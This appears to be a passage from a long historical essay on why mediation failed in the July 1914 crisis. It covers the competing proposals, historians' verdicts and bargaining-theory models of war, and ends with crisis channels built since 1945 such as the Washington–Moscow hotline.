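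Germany told France of the ultimatum at about 7 p.m. on 31 July, some hours before Pourtalès delivered it, and asked what France would do. On 1 August the French prime minister, René Viviani, now back in Paris, told the German ambassador that mobilisation did not necessarily mean war, and pointed out that the Russian ambassador was still in Vienna and the Austro-Hungarian one still in St Petersburg.

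Pourtalès handed over the declaration of war at 7.10 p.m. The note contained two phrases, one saying that Russia had refused the German demand and the other that it had not thought it necessary to answer. German officials had evidently prepared wording for either case, and both versions stayed in by mistake. Austria-Hungary did not declare war on Russia until 6 August, citing Russia's existing war with Germany as one of its reasons.

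### The misunderstanding of 1 August

On 1 August Grey and Lichnowsky briefly seemed to have found a way to keep the war out of western Europe. Grey explained the episode to the House of Commons four weeks later, in a reply recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 August 1914 vol 66 cc264-5* (1914). He said he had heard that Lichnowsky was suggesting Germany might stay neutral in a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and not attack France, if Britain stayed neutral and secured French neutrality. Grey answered at once that he was sure this could be done. He then learned that Lichnowsky meant Britain should keep France neutral while Germany fought Russia. Grey could not promise that, because it would probably have broken France's alliance with Russia.

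Lichnowsky had already telegraphed the suggestion to Berlin, presenting it as Grey's. The telegram reached Wilhelm at about the time he ordered mobilisation. He told Moltke to send the whole army east, and Moltke protested that he could not improvise a new deployment for so large a force. That night George V telegraphed that there must have been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm let the advance in the west go ahead.

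Grey was answering a question about a German publication that had made him look inconsistent, and he had an interest in blaming Lichnowsky for the confusion. But he told the Commons that Lichnowsky had sent Berlin a second telegram correcting the first, and that Germany had published only the first. The plan had little chance under either reading, because Grey's version required Germany to desert Austria-Hungary and Lichnowsky's required France to desert Russia. The fighting in Serbia would have continued in either case.

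### The proposals compared

The table shows the time between each offer and the first answer from the government whose consent mattered most. Where an offer's terms changed, the table gives the latest version.

| Proposal | Date | Who would stop | Where | What could continue | Who would guarantee the result | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-power mediation | 24–25 July | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Behind their own frontiers | Mobilisation | Nobody | One day: Germany agreed in principle |
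| Ambassadors' conference | 26 July | Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia | No line | Mobilisation | Nobody | One day: Germany refused |
| Direct talks | 26 July | Nobody | – | All measures | Nobody | Two days: Austria-Hungary refused |
| Serbia's reply as a basis for talks | 27 July | Not stated | – | Not stated | Nobody | Two days: Austria-Hungary refused |
| The Kaiser's version of the halt, as sent to Vienna | 28 July | Austria-Hungary, by implication | Belgrade and other places | Mobilisation | Austria-Hungary, by holding the territory | Three days: Austria-Hungary refused |
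| Arbitration at The Hague | 29 July | Not stated | – | Not stated | The tribunal would decide | Less than a day: Germany refused |
| Grey's version of the halt | 29–30 July | Austria-Hungary; then all powers' preparations | Belgrade and nearby territory | Occupation | Nobody, though the powers would mediate | Three days: Austria-Hungary accepted mediation but no halt |
| Sazonov's first formula | 30 July | Russia | Its own preparations | The war in Serbia | Nobody | Less than a day: Germany refused |
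| Sazonov's revised formula | 31 July | Austria-Hungary | In Serbia, no line | Russian mobilisation | Nobody, though the powers would examine the terms | No answer before war |
| Grey's four-power guarantee | 31 July | All powers | Where they stood | No further measures | Britain, France, Germany and Italy | Less than a day: Germany postponed its answer |
| German ultimatum | 31 July | Russia | On both fronts | The war in Serbia and Austro-Hungarian mobilisation | Nobody | No acceptance within twelve hours |
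| Austria-Hungary's conditional acceptance | 1 August | Russia, then Austria-Hungary in Galicia | Galicia and the Russian side of the frontier | The war in Serbia | Nobody | No answer before war |
| Neutrality in the west | 1 August | Germany | The French frontier | War in the east | Britain, for France | Collapsed the same day |

Germany usually answered within a day, while Austria-Hungary took two or three. Proposals sent to Vienna through Berlin took longer to arrive, but Berchtold also delayed on purpose. By the time he answered Grey's halt proposal, Russia had offered to stop its preparations, withdrawn the offer and mobilised its whole army.

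### Did the terms ever overlap?

The stated terms of Vienna, St Petersburg and Berlin never overlapped. Berlin and St Petersburg came fairly close on the fighting in Serbia, but Vienna's terms remained different. Vienna and Berlin wanted much the same thing on Russian mobilisation, but St Petersburg refused it.

Austria-Hungary refused at every stage to stop its campaign in Serbia. Mensdorff had told Grey on 29 July that the war must proceed because his country could not go on mobilising again and again. Grey answered that Austria-Hungary could turn Serbia into a vassal state without taking any territory. Sazonov made the same objection, using Bokhara as his example.

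From the early hours of 30 July, Germany was asking for less than Austria-Hungary was. Jagow told Goschen that day that peace was still possible if Russia accepted talks based on an occupation of Belgrade and took no step against Austria-Hungary that looked like aggression. Sazonov's revised formula was close to this. Germany and Russia would still have had to settle whether the Austro-Hungarian army could enter Belgrade before it stopped, a narrower dispute than whether it should stop at all.

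Sazonov's first formula came closest to Vienna's terms on the fighting, because it did not require a halt. For about a day, Austria-Hungary could, on paper, have continued its war and had the Russian mobilisation stopped if it dropped the demands that infringed Serbian sovereignty. Vienna would not drop them.

Over 30 and 31 July, Germany demanded more on mobilisation while Russia offered less. At 2 a.m. on 30 July Sazonov was offering to stop all preparations, while Jagow was asking only that Russia avoid aggression. By midnight on 31 July Germany was demanding demobilisation on both fronts, and Sazonov would promise only not to attack. If Germany had taken up the Russian offer on the morning of 30 July, before it lapsed that evening, and pressed Vienna on the fifth and sixth demands, it might have obtained a pause in the mobilisation it most feared.

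Neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia wanted to stop first. Bülow defends Austria-Hungary's insistence that Russia halt its mobilisation, arguing that giving way under military pressure would have been doubly damaging. Sazonov reasoned similarly. According to 1914-1918-online, he told the Russian council of ministers at the start of the crisis that Germany and Austria-Hungary had taken five years of Russian concessions as weakness, so yielding again would not guarantee peace.

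Grey's proposals of 30 and 31 July would have stopped Russia's military preparations and Austria-Hungary's advance into Serbia at the same time. When Lichnowsky asked him on 31 July to urge Russia to suspend its preparations, Grey replied that he did not see how he could unless Austria-Hungary set some limit to its advance. His terms were the fairest anyone offered, but Russia had not agreed to stop mobilising, Germany would not discuss them until Russia did, and Austria-Hungary had already decided to go on fighting.

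## Could mediation have worked? Historians and bargaining theory since 1914

### The documents, 1914–1926

In the first week of the war, people began arguing about whether mediation could have saved the peace, and for five years they had to rely on documents that governments had selected. On 6 August 1914 the British government gave Parliament a White Paper of its correspondence from 22 July to 4 August, because it needed MPs to vote money for the war. According to Gooch and Temperley, over a million copies appeared, and the paper was translated into the languages of all the more important countries. The German selection, which the Reichstag received on 4 August, was much shorter and contained no record of the negotiations with Britain.

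The British selection had gaps too. By custom, the Foreign Office did not publish conversations with friendly ambassadors without their governments' consent, and that week it had time only to show the proofs to the French, Russian and Italian ambassadors. The selection omitted the part of Buchanan's telegram of 24 July that described the talks between Poincaré and Sazonov during the French visit to Russia. Grey himself removed only one document. The Foreign Office's historical adviser, who collected the papers for the 1926 edition, called suspicions of deliberate suppression absolutely unfounded. He was defending his own department, but his volume prints the originals and marks those that had appeared in 1914, so readers can check what was left out.

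The missing passage affected the debate on mediation. In 1914 a reader could see Grey asking Germany to restrain Austria-Hungary, but had less evidence to judge whether Russia and France also needed restraining. Helfferich complained during the war that the Allied collections were incomplete on essential points. He was right, but the German collection was incomplete too, and the worst gap was in the telegrams between Berlin and Vienna. Without them, readers could not tell what Germany had said to its ally when it passed on a British proposal.

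The new republican governments in Vienna and Berlin filled that gap after the war by publishing their documents. The Austrian edition included Szögyény's reports and the minutes of the ministers' meeting of 31 July, and the German Documents included Bethmann Hollweg's instructions to Tschirschky. Both sides in the debate now had better evidence. Critics of Germany could quote the instruction of 28 July that Tschirschky must not appear to be holding Austria-Hungary back, while its defenders could quote the two urgent telegrams of 30 July, nos. 395 and 396. Readers also learned that Vienna had refused to halt even when Germany asked it to.

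These publications increased the pressure on the British government. In late 1924 Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, announced a full edition, which Ramsay MacDonald had already ordered. The editors decided to print every telegram on the origins of the war, however trivial or mistaken, because a larger selection would not have ended the suspicions. They also printed notes that officials had written on the papers at the time, without expecting publication. One was an emotional memorandum in which Crowe warned Grey, near the end of the crisis, that standing aside would ruin Britain's reputation. Grey's memoirs show that he largely agreed with this advice, but a divided cabinet kept him from acting on it or even explaining his position.

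Governments published these editions partly to fight over responsibility for the war. In 1929 the German military historian Bernhard Schwertfeger called the contest a "world war of documents". The memoirs were often less useful than the documents. Bethmann Hollweg's barely cover his own actions in July 1914. *Lord Grey And The World War*, a German critique from the 1920s, finds striking omissions and grave misrepresentations in Grey's memoirs. It suggests that his collaborator may be more to blame for them because Grey had trouble with his eyes.

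Bethmann Hollweg was more open in private. In February 1918 he told a liberal politician that the war tormented him and that he kept asking himself whether he could have avoided it. According to Jarausch, he thought only a rapprochement with Britain could have prevented it. He apparently did not think accepting the ambassadors' conference, or pressing Vienna a day earlier, would have been enough.

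### Albertini and Fischer on the missed chances

The debate over the war's origins has lasted more than a century, and 1914-1918-online describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that the war offers enough data to support any hypothesis a strategist starts with. On mediation, historians have mainly disagreed about whether Grey acted too late and whether the German government would have let him succeed.

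Luigi Albertini, whose history of the crisis appeared in Italian in 1942–43, blamed Grey for acting too late. On 31 July, Grey promised to drop Russia and France if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. Albertini thought this offer wise and skilful, but wished that Grey had made it "six or seven days earlier" (quoted in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *New Light on 1914?*, 2017). He believed that news of Russian general mobilisation had probably reached Berlin before Grey even drafted his telegram. He complained that Grey thought too slowly, and that in the decisive days he had advised everything except what would have restrained Russia and France and brought Germany and Austria-Hungary to reason.

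The best evidence for this view is that Bethmann Hollweg was telling Vienna to accept mediation within hours of receiving Grey's warning of 29 July. If he had received the warning on 25 July, he could have pressed Vienna before it declared war and before Russia mobilised any districts. But the British cabinet had not authorised Grey to threaten Germany, and Albertini's plan also required him to threaten Russia and France. Berchtold might also have refused, as he did on 30 July. An earlier warning would probably have worked only if it had frightened Bethmann Hollweg into telling Vienna that Germany would not support it beyond Belgrade, which he was unwilling to do even at the end of the month.

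Fritz Fischer, writing in the 1960s, believed that Germany gave mediation no real chance because its leaders were never seriously interested in avoiding war. He thought they held back their own mobilisation so that Russia would move first and take the blame, and that they would have gone to war even if Russia had not mobilised. He also thought Sazonov was willing to go astonishingly far to meet Austria-Hungary's wishes.

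Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote the main essay in *New Light on 1914?*, disputes both claims. He argues that Fischer almost ignored the Russian preparations that began on 24–25 July. In 1976 Ulrich Trumpener showed that the German army had more and better information about these preparations than the published diplomatic documents suggest, which makes Moltke's impatience look more like a response to Russia. Trachtenberg also points to the telegram in which Bethmann Hollweg refused to let Vienna drag Germany into a world war. Bethmann Hollweg had little reason to send it if he only wanted Russia to mobilise first.

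Sazonov's intentions are harder to establish. On 27 July he told Pourtalès that the powers should build a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, and that there must be some way to give Serbia the lesson it deserved without violating its sovereign rights. At about the same time, he telegraphed his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject from the outset any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg concludes that historians still do not know exactly what Sazonov was prepared to offer. Sazonov may have been playing for time. The best evidence against this is his formula of 30 July, which offered to stop Russian preparations, though Russia mobilised fully later that day.

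French policy also looks less helpful to mediation than the 1914 collections suggested. Trachtenberg cites a telegram of 30 July in which the Russian ambassador in Paris reported that the French had advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. A week later, after the war had started, Poincaré wrote that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation, because Germany would then remain as powerful as before. This suggests that he would have been a reluctant mediator between the two alliances once he thought his own could win, though it does not show what he wanted in July.

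### More recent verdicts

In *The Sleepwalkers*, the historian Christopher Clark draws more attention to Russia's early preparations, which he says made a European war much more likely. He also claims that Sazonov never accepted Austria-Hungary's right to take any measures against Serbia. The conversation about the golden bridge counts against that claim. Trachtenberg finds it strange that Clark leaves out Bethmann Hollweg's telegram to Vienna, the clearest sign that Germany could change course.

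Other historians put more weight on the refusals in Vienna and Berlin. Thomas Otte regards Grey's attempts to mediate as serious and reasonable. Annika Mombauer doubts that Grey could have prevented the war by acting differently, because the governments in Vienna and Berlin made the crucial decisions. Her argument is persuasive about Vienna but less so about Berlin, where a single conversation between Grey and Lichnowsky had a strong effect.

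Martel (2014) writes in *The month that changed the world* that on the morning of 30 July a diplomatic solution seemed to be within sight at last. It may have looked that way from Berlin, where the chancellor had just urged Austria-Hungary to negotiate. But Franz Joseph decided that afternoon to continue the war, and the minutes of his ministers' meeting the next day show that they thought little of the proposal.

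In the most recent study, Žukas treats the Kaiser's Halt in Belgrade proposal as a genuine but ineffective attempt at mediation. He argues that Wilhelm had already lost meaningful control of the crisis when he returned to Berlin on 27 July. This argument is too generous to Wilhelm, since nobody in Berlin had the authority to stop him from telegraphing Franz Joseph the next day. Žukas also notes that Fay saw no realistic prospect of peace after Russia's mobilisation telegram of 30 July.

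Trachtenberg asks what a settlement would have contained, whereas critics and defenders of particular governments usually discuss who accepted or refused a procedure. He finds it astonishing how little attention anyone paid to the terms in July 1914. Somebody had to work out how Austria-Hungary could receive full satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereign rights. San Giuliano's suggestion about the fifth and sixth demands was a rare attempt, and no government followed it up. Serbia might not have cooperated either. On 26 July its envoy in Russia wrote home that an Austro-Hungarian attack was desirable because it would give Serbia a splendid opportunity to unite all Serbs.

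### Did Bethmann Hollweg lose control?

Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers on 30 July that the government had lost control. Many later writers have similarly held that statesmen tried to step back at the last moment but military timetables forced them into war. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable". On this view, mediation was working, or about to work, when Russian general mobilisation ended it.

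Trachtenberg thinks this is largely correct but overlooks that the negotiations became serious because the danger of war had become real. Germany had clung to localisation because its leaders thought Russia was bluffing. On 18 July Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary, said that Russians liked to threaten with the sword but did not like to draw it for other people. Russia's partial mobilisation showed that the threat might be real. In Trachtenberg's view, this made Bethmann Hollweg abandon his policy and turn on Vienna.

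The same measures also gave German leaders a reason to fight. If Russia was already so hostile, Germany might prefer to fight while it could still hold its own, before Russia grew stronger. Trachtenberg thinks that Bethmann Hollweg felt both pressures on the night of 29–30 July, and that events could easily have gone the other way. He therefore does not believe that mediation could have proceeded normally without the generals' interference, because Germany might not have supported it at all without the military measures.

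This account gives Russia too much credit for Bethmann Hollweg's change of policy, because his main argument in no. 395 was the danger of fighting Britain. Grey's warning involved no troop movements, so a threat without mobilisation could evidently move the chancellor too.

His remark about losing control was also only partly true. He had never been able to control Berchtold or Sazonov, but he could still decide what to telegraph to Vienna. When he suspended telegram no. 441, he was choosing between the generals' advice and his own policy.

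In a study published in 1990–91, the political scientist Jack Levy asked whether the war came from bad crisis management or from leaders' interests and the limits on their choices. He concluded that the alliances, the balance of power and each government's problems at home had already made a general war quite likely by the time of the assassination. Leaders had some room for manoeuvre, but not much, and it shrank as the crisis went on.

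The mediation proposals fit this pattern well. Each time Austria-Hungary or Russia took another military step, Grey had to ask for less from Vienna or more from St Petersburg. But some of this narrowing was deliberate, since Berchtold had hurried his declaration of war to make mediation harder.

### Too many telegrams?

Another explanation is that governments had too many messages and too little time. In the 1960s the political scientist Ole Holsti coded leaders' statements in the published documents. He found that as the pressure rose, the leaders became more preoccupied with time and thought their own options were shrinking while their opponents could still choose freely. In the emperors' telegrams, for example, Wilhelm wrote that the decision lay with Nicholas, and Nicholas wrote that he could not stop his army.

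Each side expected the other to make the first concession, which hindered mediation. Faster or slower telegrams would not necessarily have changed that expectation.

The historian David Nickles, whom Žukas cites, blames the flood of telegrams. Haste can explain the crossed messages between the emperors and the gap in Sazonov's first formula.

But the longest delays had other causes. The Kaiser's proposal for a halt spent longer in Potsdam and Berlin than in transit to Vienna, and Berchtold then deliberately delayed his answer. Overload can explain why governments misunderstood some of the offers, but Austria-Hungary understood the halt proposal well enough when it refused it.

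### Why governments did not believe each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value. If both could foresee the result, they could agree to a similar settlement and avoid the destruction. There should therefore be a bargaining range, a set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon looked for reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one of these settlements.

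One reason is that each government knows more than its opponents about its own strength and willingness to fight, and has an incentive to lie about them. A government that would back down has as much reason to threaten war as one that would fight. Fearon shows that, under these conditions, the other side learns nothing from a threat that a bluffer could make without risk. Governments can make their threats believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising, but such steps can themselves cause the war.

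Fearon uses the July crisis as an example. On 18 July Jagow wrote to Lichnowsky that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Sazonov told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Sazonov was telling the truth, but Jagow had expected him to say such things even if he was bluffing.

Bethmann Hollweg had his own reason to hide how strongly he had backed Austria-Hungary, since Britain and the German public would see Germany as the aggressor if they found out. According to Fearon, he therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to support Grey's proposals for a conference. As a result, Grey may not have understood until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. If Fearon is right, German concealment caused some of the slowness for which Albertini blamed Grey.

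Fearon overstates the pretence in one respect, because Jagow openly refused the ambassadors' conference. His argument applies better to Grey's request about the Serbian reply, which Bethmann Hollweg forwarded without recommending it.

### Whom would Berchtold have believed?

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) explains why mediators often fail when they try to find out how determined each side is and tell the other. Each side has the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to its opponent. Even if the mediator learns the truth elsewhere, the side hearing it has to ask why the mediator is passing it on.

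In Kydd's model, one side is content with the way things are and must decide how much to concede to an opponent without knowing whether that opponent is willing to fight. A mediator has some information about the opponent and can speak before the offer is made. Kydd assumes that a neutral mediator values all peaceful settlements equally and loses if war breaks out. Such a mediator wants the first side to concede more, so it has a reason to say that the opponent will fight whether or not this is true. The first side knows this and ignores the warning.

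A listener has more reason to take advice to show restraint seriously when it comes from a mediator who shares the listener's aims. If the opponent were bluffing, such a mediator would gladly say so, because the listener could then get more.

Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentine president replied that the British would not fight. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav leader, that NATO's threat of a ground attack over Kosovo was serious. Russia was known to favour the Serbian side, and Milošević gave way. These two cases illustrate the theory but cannot prove it, particularly since NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks when Milošević gave way.

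On Kydd's reasoning, Grey was badly placed to warn Vienna about Russia because he wanted peace much more than he cared about the terms, and he was closer to Russia than to Austria-Hungary. Germany was the right government to deliver that warning. France and Britain were similarly well placed to tell Sazonov that the Germans meant what they said about mobilisation. Grey's four-power plan could have used these relationships if Germany had spoken in Vienna while Britain and France spoke in St Petersburg. But the French wanted Germany to speak first, and Germany did not speak seriously in Vienna until 30 July.

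In no. 395, Bethmann Hollweg warned Berchtold of Germany's weakness. He was Berchtold's closest ally, and his only reason to exaggerate it would have been to change Austria-Hungary's mind. Berchtold still refused to halt, even before Moltke's messages reassured him. His refusal is some evidence against the bargaining theory.

Kydd's model does not fit Berchtold well because it assumes that the side receiving the warning prefers peace to war and makes excessive demands only because it misjudges its opponent. Berchtold did not want to preserve the status quo. A credible warning about Russia could make the war look more dangerous to him, but it could not make him value a peace in which the Serbian army survived.

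Kydd also considers why anyone would accept a mediator who favours the other side. He suggests that a social norm can help if refusing mediation makes a government look weak, as though it had something to hide. A similar norm existed in 1914. Bethmann Hollweg and Tisza feared that a flat refusal would make their governments look guilty of the war, so they forwarded proposals without supporting them, or accepted mediation on conditions that removed its purpose. The norm therefore encouraged polite answers rather than real acceptance, which made it harder for Grey to judge how his proposals had been received.

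### Fearon's first-strike model, with numbers

Fearon's second reason is a commitment problem. Both sides may know everything about each other and still fail to reach a settlement because neither can trust the other to keep it. He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but without a sheriff neither can safely turn around, because each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

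Suppose that states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and that A's share is *x*. A wins everything with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. Each side also loses 0.05 by fighting, measured in the same units as *x*.

A can expect 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 from attacking first, so it will hold off only if its share is at least 0.55. B has the same advantage if it attacks first, so it also needs at least 0.55. The two demands add up to 1.10, but there is only 1 to share, so no division can keep both sides from attacking.

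Both would still be better off at peace. An equal division gives each 0.5, whereas if they attacked at the same moment, each would have an even chance of winning and could expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. But either can expect 0.55 by striking first while the other keeps its promise.

If war instead costs each side 0.15, A needs at least 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 and B will let A have up to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 is stable. In general, a stable range exists when the two sides' costs add up to more than the difference between A's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second. That difference is 0.2 here, which is more than the total of 0.1 when each side's cost is 0.05 but less than the total of 0.3 when it is 0.15.

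| A's chance if A / B strikes first | Cost to each side | Least A will take | Most B will let A have | Stable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A mediator who only carries messages cannot help in the first row. Even if the messages are accurate and both sides sincerely prefer peace, the odds and the costs stay the same. In the second row, such a mediator could help the two sides find a division they had missed.

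A standstill can help in the first row because it changes the odds. Striking first is worth less if neither side can prepare an attack without the other noticing and responding. In the third row, a standstill brings A's chances to 0.54 and 0.46, and a narrow range appears even though the costs of war are unchanged. If the standstill completely removed the advantage of striking first, as in the last row, the range would be as wide as the one that higher costs produced.

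The standstill has to be verified, because a promise to stop preparing does not reduce the advantage of striking first, and may increase it if the other side relaxes. In 1914 the Germans had only their own reports and the Russian generals' word of honour to go by. Nobody proposed posting neutral officers at railway stations or agreeing on a list of permitted measures.

Still, a mobilisation of this size was hard to hide for long. Regular inspection might have given each side a useful day or two of warning, but it would not have produced the last row of the table. Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, so if both armies stood still and the talks then failed, Germany would have had a head start. Germany would have worried about whatever Russia had completed before the pause. A fair standstill would have had to specify where each army stopped and how much notice it had to give before starting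 again, and Grey's proposals included neither term.

### How well the model fits 1914

Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantage caused the war in this simple way. European leaders had lived with the same armies and railways for years without attacking each other. They began to worry about striking first only late in the July 1914 crisis, and even then they saw political reasons to let the enemy move first.

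Fearon thinks the advantage more likely narrowed the bargaining range and so made other problems harder to solve. When the range is narrow, a few threatening moves may be enough to prevent an agreement. This fits the two days in which Russia went from partial to general mobilisation and Germany went from asking for restraint to demanding demobilisation.

The numbers in the model are also governments' beliefs. Van Evera calls the European faith in attack before 1914 a "cult of the offensive" and considers it a principal cause of the war. If generals exaggerated the benefits of attacking, the bargaining range was wider than their governments believed. Better information could in principle have helped, but a mediator would have needed access to war plans that states had strong reasons to hide, and enough authority to contradict the general staffs that had written them.

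The simple model also leaves out allies. Suppose state A's ally will bear two-thirds of its costs. A's cost falls from 0.15 to 0.05, while its opponent's stays at 0.15. With the same odds as before, A now insists on at least 0.55, and the opponent will concede no more than 0.55. The range of settlements both would accept has shrunk to a single point, even if the ally does nothing to improve A's chance of winning. If the ally threatens to stop sharing the costs, the range widens again. Germany had roughly this power over Austria-Hungary in July 1914, which was more than any neutral mediator could offer.

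Fearon's most serious omission is a party that wants a local war. He assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and that war is a wasteful way to get a share. Berchtold wanted to break the Serbian army, which fighting might achieve but Serbia could hardly concede in a treaty. There was also a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia separate from the one between Russia and Germany. A standstill between Russia and Germany could have reduced the danger of a European war, but Austria-Hungary had little reason to fear a first strike by Serbia, so removing that fear would not have given Vienna a reason to stop.

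Dale Copeland, in his reply to Trachtenberg, goes further and argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a localised punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong later. If he is right, Grey's mediation was hopeless even in Berlin. The telegrams of 30 July are hard to reconcile with this view of Bethmann Hollweg's aims, but it may be closer to what Moltke wanted.

Fearon has a separate model for fears of this kind. Suppose that full control of the disputed good is worth 1 to a rising state's rival this year, and nine-tenths as much each year after that, for a total of 10. The rising state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now and a 0.6 chance from next year on, and war would reduce the rival's expected gain by 1. If the rival fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning 10, so it can expect 6 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the rising state can demand 0.7 of the good every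 year from next year. Even if the rival received everything this year, the 0.3 left to it in later years would be worth only 2.7 today, for a total of 3.7. The rival will therefore prefer to fight now, unless something binds the rising state to remain moderate once it is stronger.

German leaders had this fear about Russia, and Berchtold had it about Serbia. In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914, but not two years later. A standstill of a few weeks would not have removed that fear. Grey's four-power guarantee of 31 July came closer to addressing Berchtold's fear about Serbia, but the powers would have had to enforce it for years.

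## Crisis channels built since 1945

Since 1945, governments have set up crisis channels, which are communication links with rules for their use, before crises start. These channels address narrow problems that also troubled diplomats in 1914, such as slow or crossed messages and misread military moves. They cannot make a rising state keep its promises or persuade a government to give up a war it wants.

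### The Washington–Moscow hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and some of their messages travelled little faster than the Kaiser's halt proposal had in 1914. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a long private letter that suggested a way out. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encipher it and send it in sections, so nearly twelve hours passed before Washington had the whole text. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which set a harder condition by demanding that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell which letter represented Soviet policy. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba and had his answer read out on the radio to save time.

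These difficulties led to the hotline, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*. The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 that created a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each government's main duties, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), were to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to reply.

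The 1963 hotline carried only text. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes teletype terminals joined by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each leader wrote in his own language, and translators at the other end worked from the original. This was slower than talking, but it left a record and gave the recipient time to think. A log of numbered and timed messages might also have spared Wilhelm and Nicholas some of their confusion in 1914.

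Neither government wanted to show the other its encryption methods, so, according to Crypto Museum, they used cipher machines made in Norway, which both could accept as neutral. The museum says the link began working on 13 July 1963. Electrospaces (2012), a website on communications security, gives 30 August. The later date is probably right, because the website reproduces a press photograph of 17 July in which Soviet technicians are still preparing the equipment. Washington's first test message was the typists' sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet. Operators have tested the line around the clock ever since.

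In 1984 the two governments added facsimile machines, which were faster and could send maps. In 1990 they agreed on a separate voice line. Electrospaces explains that leaders can use it for routine business and usually schedule their calls so that interpreters are ready.

The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying towards it only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson replied that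 he was pressing Israel to stop, but also moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Israel and Syria accepted a ceasefire that day.

The hotline's record in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is less impressive. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The next night he sent the most dangerous message of the crisis, writing that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region alone if the Americans would not join it. His ambassador read this to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone. American officials put their forces on a higher alert worldwide before replying through the Soviet embassy. The hotline was working, but neither government used it for these messages, and Washington left Moscow to discover the alert for itself.

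### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other, and their crews sometimes aimed guns or steered toward the other ship to make it turn away. A collision could have killed sailors before any leader knew of the encounter. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, notes that the naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each and credits this to their practical approach and the lack of political attention.

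The agreement told captains to keep clear of each other's formations and forbade mock attacks. The two navies also promised to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. They would exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, not through foreign ministers. Officers met every year to review complaints. In 1973, after the first meeting, the two governments added a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

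Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement taking effect. This is the clearest figure available for any crisis channel, though improving relations between the two governments probably account for part of the fall. The annual meetings may have mattered as much as the rules, because a captain who broke the rules knew that his own admirals would have to answer for it.

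The agreement did less when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, in protest because the Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed. In April 2016, when the agreement was still in force, Russian attack aircraft flew very low past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

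### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital for routine military notifications. The existing hotline was for emergencies, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement covered only ships and aircraft. The two offices began work on 1 April 1988. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

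Duty officers staff the American center around the clock, translating and sending notifications in six languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. A typical message gives notice of a missile test, a military exercise or the movement of a treaty-limited weapon. Because the treaties oblige each government to send these messages, nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to get in touch. The two centers exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988 under two agreements. By 1997 the American center was handling 15,000 notifications under twenty agreements, FAS reports, although by then it also had links to many other countries.

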